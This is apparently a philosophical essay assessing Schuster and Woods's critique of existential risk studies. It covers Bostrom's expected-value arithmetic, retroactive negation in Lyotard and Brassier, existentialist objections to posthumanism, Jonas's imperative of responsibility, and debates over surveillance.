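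Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, quotes this passage as an instance of what he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". A critic complains that a strong claim about the future is implausible and poorly supported. Instead of supplying more evidence, the defender replies that the claim deserves at least, say, a 1 per cent chance, and that 1 per cent of an enormous stake is still enormous. Thorstad answers that the same reply could be used to defend any story about the future. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and says he would happily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most detailed stories about the far future must have very low probabilities because at most one of them can be true, so no more than a hundred could have a 1 per cent chance each.

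Richard Yetter-Chappell, a philosopher whom Thorstad also accuses of the gambit, objected in the comments that he had been making a point about logic. Thorstad had called the evidence for one such claim "inconclusive", and inconclusive evidence does not reduce a probability to almost zero. Yetter-Chappell added that the time of carols is far less credible than the claim he was defending, and that his 1 per cent was only illustrative. He is right about the logic, but both of them still need an argument for a particular probability, which is what Thorstad had asked for. Thorstad's request is a sharper version of Schuster and Woods's complaint, and he makes it while accepting expected value for the sake of argument.

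The comparison with insurance is also less damaging than it looks, because insurers do not work only from past claims. American law requires them to consider detailed scenarios of terrorist attacks that have never happened and to estimate what each would cost. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) want to extend this practice to advanced AI. They think the main difficulty is that analysts cannot list all the disasters that would need a probability. Some have happened, some have only been imagined, and some nobody has thought of. They propose that one group write specific stories of catastrophe, with places, actors and turning points, while a separate group of underwriters judges how likely each is and how much harm it would do. An agency would then publish the story with the revised estimate and repeat the process.

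On The Good Robot, Schuster praised the field's speculative imagination, and Woods said that we should read science fiction, speculate and plan for risk, as long as we do it historically. The proposal lets people with their training write the scenarios and leaves the probability estimates to underwriters. An underwriter who has not written a scenario is freer to call it nearly impossible. Carpenter and colleagues hope that this separation will restrain both panic and complacency.

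Carpenter and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for speculating. Suppose that an imagined disaster strikes at an average rate λ and does average harm ξ, and that an analyst who doesn't speculate takes it into account only with probability π. That analyst's estimate of expected harm is then too low by (1 − π)λξ. This follows easily if the underwriters have λ and ξ about right, but Carpenter and colleagues admit that without a real catastrophe there is "no reality check". They allow for mistakes about the size of the losses, but assume that these average out to zero. In part of the argument they also assume that every imagined event has a positive probability. Schuster and Woods could object to both assumptions, and the second is close to the confusion they criticize.

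### What will have happened

Schuster and Woods connect the field's use of probability with its use of time. They say that Ord and others reason in the "future anterior", the tense of "will have happened". Simmons (2016) explains in *Reasoning the Disaster* that a prediction places an event in the future, whereas the future anterior looks back on the event from a still later time. A writer who uses it about extinction looks back at the present from a time after extinction has happened.

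Woods made the political objection on The Good Robot, where he said that thinkers in the field imagine an extinction far in the future and then use it to "rewrite the significance of history", so that colonial genocide and the wars of the twentieth century look minor. This fairly describes Bostrom's remark about ripples. But the tense has other uses. Simmons draws on the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who thinks we usually know that a catastrophe is possible, or even probable, but don't believe it will occur. Looking back on it as if it had happened could make it credible enough for us to prevent it. Dupuy worries that people too readily treat the likely as impossible, while Schuster and Woods have the opposite worry about Bostrom.

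Schuster and Woods find a more extreme use of the tense in what they call retroactive negation, the idea that a future extinction already cancels meaning in the present. They attribute this idea to Jean-François Lyotard and Ray Brassier, two philosophers outside existential risk studies.

Lyotard's version is a dialogue in *The Inhuman* between "He" and "She". The sun will die in several billion years. "He" argues that an ordinary death leaves other people to think about it, but the sun's death will leave no thought at all. He calls this the only serious question facing humanity today, and says that wars, political disputes and even passions are "dead already". Schuster and Woods see a similarity to Bostrom's ranking of disasters. They also note that "He" exaggerates, and that Lyotard himself was arguing against the idea that thought could continue without a body. Woodward likewise treats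 the solar catastrophe as a fable. He explains in *The End of Time* that Lyotard saw it as a story people tell to justify research and development once they have stopped believing in human emancipation. Complexity trying to survive replaces humanity as the story's hero.

In *Nihil Unbound*, Brassier argues without irony that leaving the solar system would only postpone the end, because the expanding universe will eventually tear matter apart. He puts this a trillion trillion trillion years away, which is 10³⁶ years, though the figure he gives in brackets is 10¹⁷²⁸. He writes that extinction on this scale "already cancels" the relation between being and meaning. He is mainly attacking the belief that human consciousness stands above the physical world and gives it meaning, rather than discussing the death of a species.

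This is a weak argument that nothing matters now. Thomas Nagel pointed out in "The Absurd" (1971) that if our actions will not matter in a million years, then by the same reasoning the state of things in a million years need not matter to us now. Brassier has a better case against anyone who thinks that meaning is permanent or guaranteed, but the philosophers whom Schuster and Woods defend do not believe this.

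Brassier treats extinction as certain and concludes that the present has lost its special standing, whereas Ord thinks that we will probably avoid catastrophe this century and that the chance of failing makes the present exceptionally important. Schuster and Woods note this contrast, calling the two positions "almost opposing limit cases". Bostrom's comparison of past disasters to ripples lowers their rank, which is objectionable, but does not deprive them of meaning.

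### Doubts about the end of the universe

Schuster and Woods use Brassier to criticize existential risk theorists, who "seem to ignore the inevitable" or quietly choose a nearer end for their calculations. They then criticize Brassier himself for treating cosmology as settled. They cite the physicists Paul Steinhardt and Neil Turok, who have proposed models of a universe without a single beginning or end, and complain that Brassier supports his account with only two scientific references. They say the science behind an argument that depends so heavily on unobservable events must be absolute.

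Schuster and Woods can reasonably ask this of Brassier, but their own cosmology is shaky. They tie heat death, the state in which the universe has no usable energy left, to the theory of cosmic inflation. That theory describes a burst of expansion in the first instant of the universe, and heat death could happen without such a burst. Steinhardt and Turok's work is relevant because a cyclic universe might avoid heat death, but the sun would still die. Schuster and Woods acknowledge that they lack the expertise to settle the matter.

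The two uses of cosmology also conflict. If the end of the universe is too uncertain to support Brassier's conclusions, Schuster and Woods cannot also accuse Bostrom of denying "the inevitability of extinction" on a cosmic scale. They could instead make the weaker claim that nobody has shown that intelligent life can last for ever, but Bostrom can accept that.

### How long a future the argument needs

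Bostrom more or less accepts that humanity's future is finite. His 2013 definition of existential risk refers to "premature" extinction, which makes sense only if some extinctions would not be premature. His estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives stops after a billion years, long before the sun dies, and he states this limit openly. A finite future can still be large enough for his argument.

A more serious problem is whether humanity would survive long enough to enjoy it. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works with a simple model, taken from Ord, in which every century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If r is Ord's 1 in 6 and never falls, the future is worth only five centuries like this one. Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk, one chance in a hundred million, can be put into the same model. With Bostrom's billion people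 in each century, it is worth:

10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ lives ÷ 1/6 = 60 lives

Bostrom calculated a figure of a hundred million. Surprisingly, reducing risk in one century is less valuable when the estimated risk is high, because a catastrophe in a later century will probably destroy whatever we save. The figures rise if value grows over time, but they stay modest at a risk of 20 per cent per century. Even if value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth less than five times the value of the present century.

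Longtermists can avoid this objection by supposing that we live in a "time of perils", when risk is high but will soon drop. Thorstad replies in *Epistemics (Part 10)* that risk would have to fall very far, perhaps by a factor of 10,000 or more, and stay low for a million or even a billion years. Yetter-Chappell's illustrative 1 per cent was the probability he gave to such a drop. At that probability, Bostrom's sum would still come to roughly a million lives, so the dispute depends on a probability that nobody can check. Schuster and Woods would have done better to press this point than to invoke the end of the universe.

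Schuster and Woods suggest that it "might almost be better" to think about politics on arbitrary, middling timescales, such as the 100,000 years of Michael Madsen's documentary *Into Eternity*, about a Finnish nuclear waste store that must stay sealed for that long. They prefer such timescales to undated goals like protecting the "future of life". Recommending an arbitrary limit is odd after accusing others of choosing one, but the nuclear waste example shows that there can be a reason for a limit.

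A limit of 100,000 years would weaken Bostrom's argument but not refute it. On his other assumptions, the future would hold 10¹² lives instead of 10¹⁶, and the tiny reduction in risk he considers would be worth ten thousand lives, which no longer outweighs every other good cause. But 10¹² is still more than a hundred times the number of people now alive, so anyone who counts future lives as Bostrom does would still think extinction far worse than a war that killed almost everyone.

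## The meaning of "existential" and the case against remaking humans

Schuster and Woods's third critique is that Bostrom misjudges what would make the lives in a long future worth living. They say that writers in the field use "existential" to mean only that the whole of human existence is at stake, and ignore the philosophers who made the word important. Those philosophers held that people find meaning, and care for one another, as finite beings who are mortal, limited and without guarantees. Bostrom's long-term answer to existential risk is for humans to become posthuman, and as Schuster and Woods read him, mortality is one of the problems this would solve. They conclude that for Bostrom "the greatest existential risk is to remain existential", and that he would "de-existentialize" the people he means to save by removing the precariousness that gives their lives meaning.

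### Care and finitude

Schuster and Woods use "existential thought" broadly to mean philosophies that start from embodied, first-person life instead of God, nature or data. They accept that science can learn a great deal about people, but argue that no outside description can fully replace the experience of living a life. A doctor can estimate how long a patient has left, but the patient has to decide how to spend the time. Each person is both an object in the world and someone to whom the world matters, which Simone de Beauvoir called the "irreducible ambiguity" of lived experience.

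Schuster and Woods take their account of care from Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927). Heidegger argued that people perceive things as already mattering to them, rather than perceiving neutral objects and then deciding which ones matter. Someone running for a train sees from the station clock that she is late before she could describe the clock's shape. Heidegger used "care" to mean this whole involvement with one's own possibilities and eventual death, the things around one, and other people.

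Even a torturer has care in Heidegger's sense, because his work and his future matter to him, so having it does not make a person kind. Schuster and Woods grant that people can neglect one another, and they quote the feminist scholar María Puig de la Bellacasa, who writes of care that "it can do good; it can oppress." They need a further moral premise to get from Heidegger's care to a duty to look after each other, and Heidegger does not supply one.

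Schuster and Woods have other reasons to move beyond Heidegger. He held fascist and anti-Semitic convictions, and the human being he describes has no race, sex or parents and, they add, "doesn't eat". Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon wrote about the lived experience of gender and race, including the greater danger people face when others treat their bodies as inferior. Schuster and Woods infer that reducing existential risk makes sense "only in confronting concrete situations of suffering" such as colonialism and sexism. "Only" is too strong, since a government could deflect an asteroid without confronting either. Beauvoir and Fanon's work also makes it harder to praise precariousness, because much of the insecurity they describe is an injustice that people should end. Anyone who defends finitude therefore has to separate the insecurity of being alive from the insecurity that some people impose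 on others.

### A shared word

The reviewer for the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective who saw an irony at the heart of the book calls the shared term "existential" a "coincidence of word choice". The reviewer is probably Adam Riggio, whose 2022 essay "The Weak-Willed Heart of Transhumanism's Dreaming" is listed in the Collective's *Site Bibliography*. If the critique rested on the word alone, it would be a pun, because Bostrom defined his term when he introduced it and had no duty to discuss its other uses. But if he had written "terminal risk" instead, Schuster and Woods could still ask whether his posthumans would have lost something that people need.

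Schuster and Woods also argue that existential philosophers were thinking about extinction from the start. Their best evidence is an essay Nietzsche drafted in 1873, which opens with a fable about "clever beasts" who invent knowledge on a remote star and die when the star cools. Nietzsche remarks that when the human intellect is gone, "nothing will have happened." Their other example, the opening of Kierkegaard's *Fear and Trembling* (1843), fits less well because humanity continues in it. Kierkegaard imagines generations replacing one another like leaves in a forest, with oblivion always waiting, and he fears that such a life would be empty.

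Schuster and Woods may be right that nobody in the field discusses the adjective "existential", although researchers had argued about the definition of "existential risk" for years. But the philosophical connection was not new. Three years before the book, Hecker's Cambridge politics dissertation, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (2018), read the field through Heidegger and two of his students, Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders. Hecker wrote as an outside observer, so the dissertation does not refute the complaint about people in the field. It also supports much of what Schuster and Woods say. Hecker concludes that existential risk researchers want to save humanity by "a logic that cannot make sense of this concept", because they treat the future as a technical problem to optimise.

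Hecker's reading of Heidegger is less helpful to Schuster and Woods. Heidegger knew about nuclear weapons, but Hecker finds no sign in his writings that he thought human survival worth struggling for. He even classed thinking about catastrophe as "technological behaviour", part of the urge to master the world that he wanted people to give up. A philosopher can therefore put care at the centre of human life and still offer no argument against extinction. Anders, who campaigned against the bomb, found this intolerable. In Hecker's translation, he protested that in a time "of camps and of 'the bomb'" the real task was to keep actual human beings safe. Anders and Arendt believed that people could no longer take a future for granted and had to secure it by their own decisions. This is existential thought about extinction in the full sense, and like Bostrom, they considered the problem urgent.

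Anders Sandberg, who works in the field, polled transhumanists informally and found that many had turned to the movement in search of a meaningful life. He described many of them as "clearly existentialist in outlook". Schuster and Woods quote the poll but dismiss this existentialism as self-centred fantasy. Transhumanists have a stronger claim to existentialism than that suggests. By Schuster and Woods's own account, existence is "not beholden to any biological destiny", and a person who wants to escape ageing could say the same.

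### Would posthumans be finite?

The critique also assumes that care requires finitude and that posthumans would not be finite. Whether both assumptions can be true depends on what finitude means. If it means that people can be hurt and can lose what they love, then care probably does require it, since nobody would need to look after a child whom nothing could harm. But posthumans would be finite in this sense too. Even if medicine abolished ageing, a person and everyone she loved would still be mortal. If she had a one in 2,000 chance each year of dying in an accident, she would live for 2,000 years on average, and her chance of reaching 10,000 would be below 1 per cent.

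If finitude means a life of roughly the present length, posthumans would lack it, but it is much less clear that care depends on this. One argument is that a short life forces people to choose, and that having to choose makes what they choose matter. A very long life might well make some choices less pressing, but others would matter just as much, because a child grows up only once and a betrayed friend may never forgive. Schuster and Woods cite the philosopher Emmanuel Lévinas, who wrote that a being without anxiety would be infinite, and that such a being is a contradiction. This does not settle whether care requires a short life, since a being that lives for 2,000 years is still finite.

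Bostrom's own classification of existential risks assumes that posthumans remain vulnerable. In what he calls a whimper, the things we value almost entirely disappear from a posthuman civilisation, and in his example the minds that still spend resources on them may die out. Schuster and Woods also create a difficulty for themselves by pointing out, against Bostrom, that even transhuman minds will have to reckon with the end of the universe. If so, no technology can free anyone from finitude, and Schuster and Woods can object only to the attempt to escape it.

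The tone of Bostrom's utopian writing is better evidence for their reading. In *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008), a posthuman narrator tells the human reader that it hopes to be "a coming phase of you, like the flower that follows the seed". An early version, excerpted in the blog post *Letter from Utopia* (2007), more bluntly challenges readers "to grow up" and tells them that they need technology to do so. A seed that never flowers has failed, so the comparison implies that an ordinary human life is unfinished. This supports Schuster and Woods's charge that Bostrom looks down on the human condition.

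The narrator also says it describes its life "that you may choose it for yourself". Bostrom has written elsewhere that transhumanists want individuals to decide which enhancements to use, and want parents normally to make such choices about having children. Anyone may therefore decline to become posthuman, but if everyone declined permanently, that would count as an existential disaster under his 2002 definition.

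Bostrom's concern with risk can also be separated from his transhumanism. A writer for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies found his idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk as a threat. Schuster and Woods's critique applies best to an extreme case in which a benevolent superintelligence solves every problem and leaves people with nothing meaningful to do. Bostrom has since taken up that worry in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about what people would live for once technology had solved their practical problems.

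### Why accept death at all?

The hardest challenge to Schuster and Woods comes from the left. Ray Brassier, whose work on cosmic extinction they also discuss, defends what he calls Prometheanism, the project of remaking the conditions of human life. He wants to do this for social justice and considers Bostrom's version right-wing. Brassier thinks existential philosophers protect a supposed balance between what is given to us, such as birth and death, and what we make of it. He sees nothing sacred in that balance and asks "what exactly is reasonable" about accepting birth, suffering and death as givens.

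Schuster and Woods accept that people already live with and through machines, and they do not claim that the present human condition is sacred. But they argue that the absence of a natural balance doesn't mean people should remake everything, especially to suit human interests. They add that Brassier's nihilism gives him no grounds for treating the progress of reason as an obligation. They also warn that technologies powerful enough to remake the human condition might escape collective control, so that nobody could undo a mistake. In their view, people must not use their capacity to revise their lives in a way that destroys it.

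This last reply is the best argument in the chapter. It gives even someone who hates death a reason for caution, because a person who changes what she is may also change the judgement she would need to see that the change was wrong. But it counts only against irreversible changes, so it does not rule out a treatment that slowed ageing and that people could stop taking. Death, too, is irreversible and leaves a person unable to revise anything.

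The argument also brings Schuster and Woods closer to the people they criticise, because all of them want to keep humanity's options open. Bostrom's definition of existential risk concerns permanent losses, and Ord's Long Reflection would postpone humanity's largest changes. The two sides disagree about whether staying human for ever would waste those options or be one good way to use them.

### Responsibility without a sum

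Schuster and Woods turn to Hans Jonas for a positive reason to prevent extinction. Jonas, a Jewish student of Heidegger's, rebuilt existential thought after the Second World War. He argued that evolution had produced, in humans, beings capable of taking responsibility, and from this he derived a duty to ensure that such beings continue to exist. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he stated this duty as a rule: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth."

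Jonas thought older moral philosophies had assumed that the human condition would stay the same and that people could affect only what was near them. Nuclear weapons, environmental destruction and genetic engineering had made both assumptions false. He proposed a new duty to leave future people a world in which they too could be responsible. He did not think anyone had a duty to make them perfect or abolish their suffering, and he feared that technology was drifting into an "automatic utopianism" that nobody had chosen.

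Jonas gives Schuster and Woods a reason, found nowhere else in the book, to put human survival first without relying on Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives. His rule holds whether the future contains a trillion people or a few million, so the doubts about tiny probabilities do not affect it. But the rule can't be used to decide how much to spend on asteroids and how much on pandemics. It is also unclear whether it rules out posthumans, who might be able to take responsibility as well as we can. Jonas excludes some of them by asking for "a mankind worthy of the human name", but he would need to say which changes make people unworthy of it. Schuster and Woods follow Jonas only in part, because he wanted a habitable world "through all future time" and they prefer shorter horizons.

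Schuster and Woods also want to extend the duty beyond humans, drawing on Deborah Bird Rose's *Wild Dog Dreaming* (2011), which grew out of work on reconciliation between Indigenous people and settlers in Australia. Rose calls her view ecological existentialism. She describes a kinship among living things that has no final goal and "no deus ex machina to rescue us", and finds both joy and danger in it. Schuster and Woods base their alternative, existential ecology, on this idea, partly because people can practise it now, without trillion-dollar industries. It is attractive as an attitude to risk, but it gives little guidance about what to do when the interests of species conflict. Someone who wipes out a malarial mosquito to protect children is caring for one species at the expense of another. Schuster and Woods also don't really reject rescue by technology, since they say that new technologies,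 along with care, have helped people survive catastrophes, including the COVID-19 pandemic.

### New forms and old ones

Schuster and Woods joke that at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, the future of humanity was "not to be human anymore". The critic Adam Kirsch similarly argues in *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023) that transhumanists and the more radical environmentalists both want a world without us. In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) defends transhumanism against Kirsch and the science journalist Adam Becker, whose *More Everything Forever* (2025) attacks Silicon Valley's plans for the future. The essay doesn't reply to *Calamity Theory*, but parts of it apply to all three books.

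Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, begins by arguing that any future, whatever one's politics, logically requires people to manage existential risks successfully. This is true if "existential" refers to extinction, and Schuster and Woods would agree. But it does not support the parts of Bostrom's definition that concern lost potential, because a society can deflect asteroids without wanting to become posthuman.

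His second argument, drawn from biology, is that new forms of life do not have to extinguish old ones. Bacteria flourished after more complex cells evolved, and birds diversified alongside mammals. A posthuman future could therefore still contain ordinary humans, and Ćirković says that most living transhumanists do not want humans to go extinct. He is right that replacement isn't necessary, but his examples can't show that it is unlikely. Humans are a new form of life too, and they have exterminated many older ones. Schuster and Woods also worry about domination, which could happen even if humans survived. Bacteria do well among animals because they need very little of what animals want, whereas humans and posthumans might want the same land and energy.

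Ćirković defines transhumanism as any view that people can rationally improve the human condition by solving problems. By that definition, Schuster and Woods are nearly transhumanists themselves. They object to a narrower and more ambitious programme, which Ćirković would have to defend separately.

### Surveillance, enhancement and consent

Ćirković also challenges Kirsch's humanism by asking what would happen when a liberal society that values privacy met a fanatical terrorist armed with existing weapons of mass destruction. He turns to the bioethicists Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who argued in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that human morality may be inadequate for dealing with modern dangers. They favour "moral bioenhancement", which means using biomedical methods to make people behave better, and Schuster and Woods report their suggestion that men in particular should undergo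 it. Schuster and Woods find it ironic that anyone would treat toxic masculinity with a quick fix from above, and they prefer the slower work of achieving gender justice without coercion. A more practical objection is that the fanatic would not volunteer, so the treatment would work only if a government forced it on people.

Schuster and Woods also criticise the support for surveillance in the field. They write that Bostrom and others consider pervasive surveillance, perhaps under a benevolent authoritarian government, the most likely way to stop people bent on destroying the world. Bostrom's argument in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) is more conditional. He argues that if some discovery made mass destruction easy, civilisation would probably be devastated unless it had much stronger preventive policing, global governance, or both. His example is a world in which anyone could build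 a nuclear bomb from common materials. He describes a system in which everyone wears a monitoring device, but he does not claim to know that such a discovery is coming, and he acknowledges that the same powers could serve a tyranny.

Schuster and Woods reply that no such system would stop every malicious person and that it would create new existential risks. Both points are fair, but the first applies even more strongly to their own proposal. They suggest that the only way to truly reduce existential risks may be "to convince everyone to share the planet", including its burdens. Suppose that one person in a million, or about 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, would kill everyone if they could. If persuasion and fairer societies won over nine in ten of them, 800 would remain, and it might take only one of them to kill everyone.

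Schuster and Woods call the risk of mass violence by states and smaller groups "paramount" and admit that existential thought alone won't stop catastrophes. Their approach is more convincing for states. Governments can negotiate, and many dangers, from nuclear war to climate change, come from governments and companies that are accountable to someone. On The Good Robot, Schuster called consent, consultation and cooperation "basic social glue, that makes the world less risky", and argued that capitalism adds to the danger by making everyone economically insecure. This argument is plausible for wars and arms races, but cooperation does little to stop a loner who wants to release a pathogen. That person has to be denied the materials. Laws that restrict dangerous materials can have democratic consent, and they intrude on far fewer people than universal monitoring does.

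*Democratising Risk*, by the existential risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, shares this concern for democracy but proposes a smaller change. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the question of what kind of future would be best. Transhumanists and existential ecologists could then study pandemics together, and the public would have more say over what to do about them. That would remove much of what Schuster and Woods dislike in Bostrom's definition without asking anyone to adopt a philosophy of finitude. Schuster and Woods want a larger change, perhaps a planetary government built on consent and hospitality, though they concede that "we still have to invent what this will look like".
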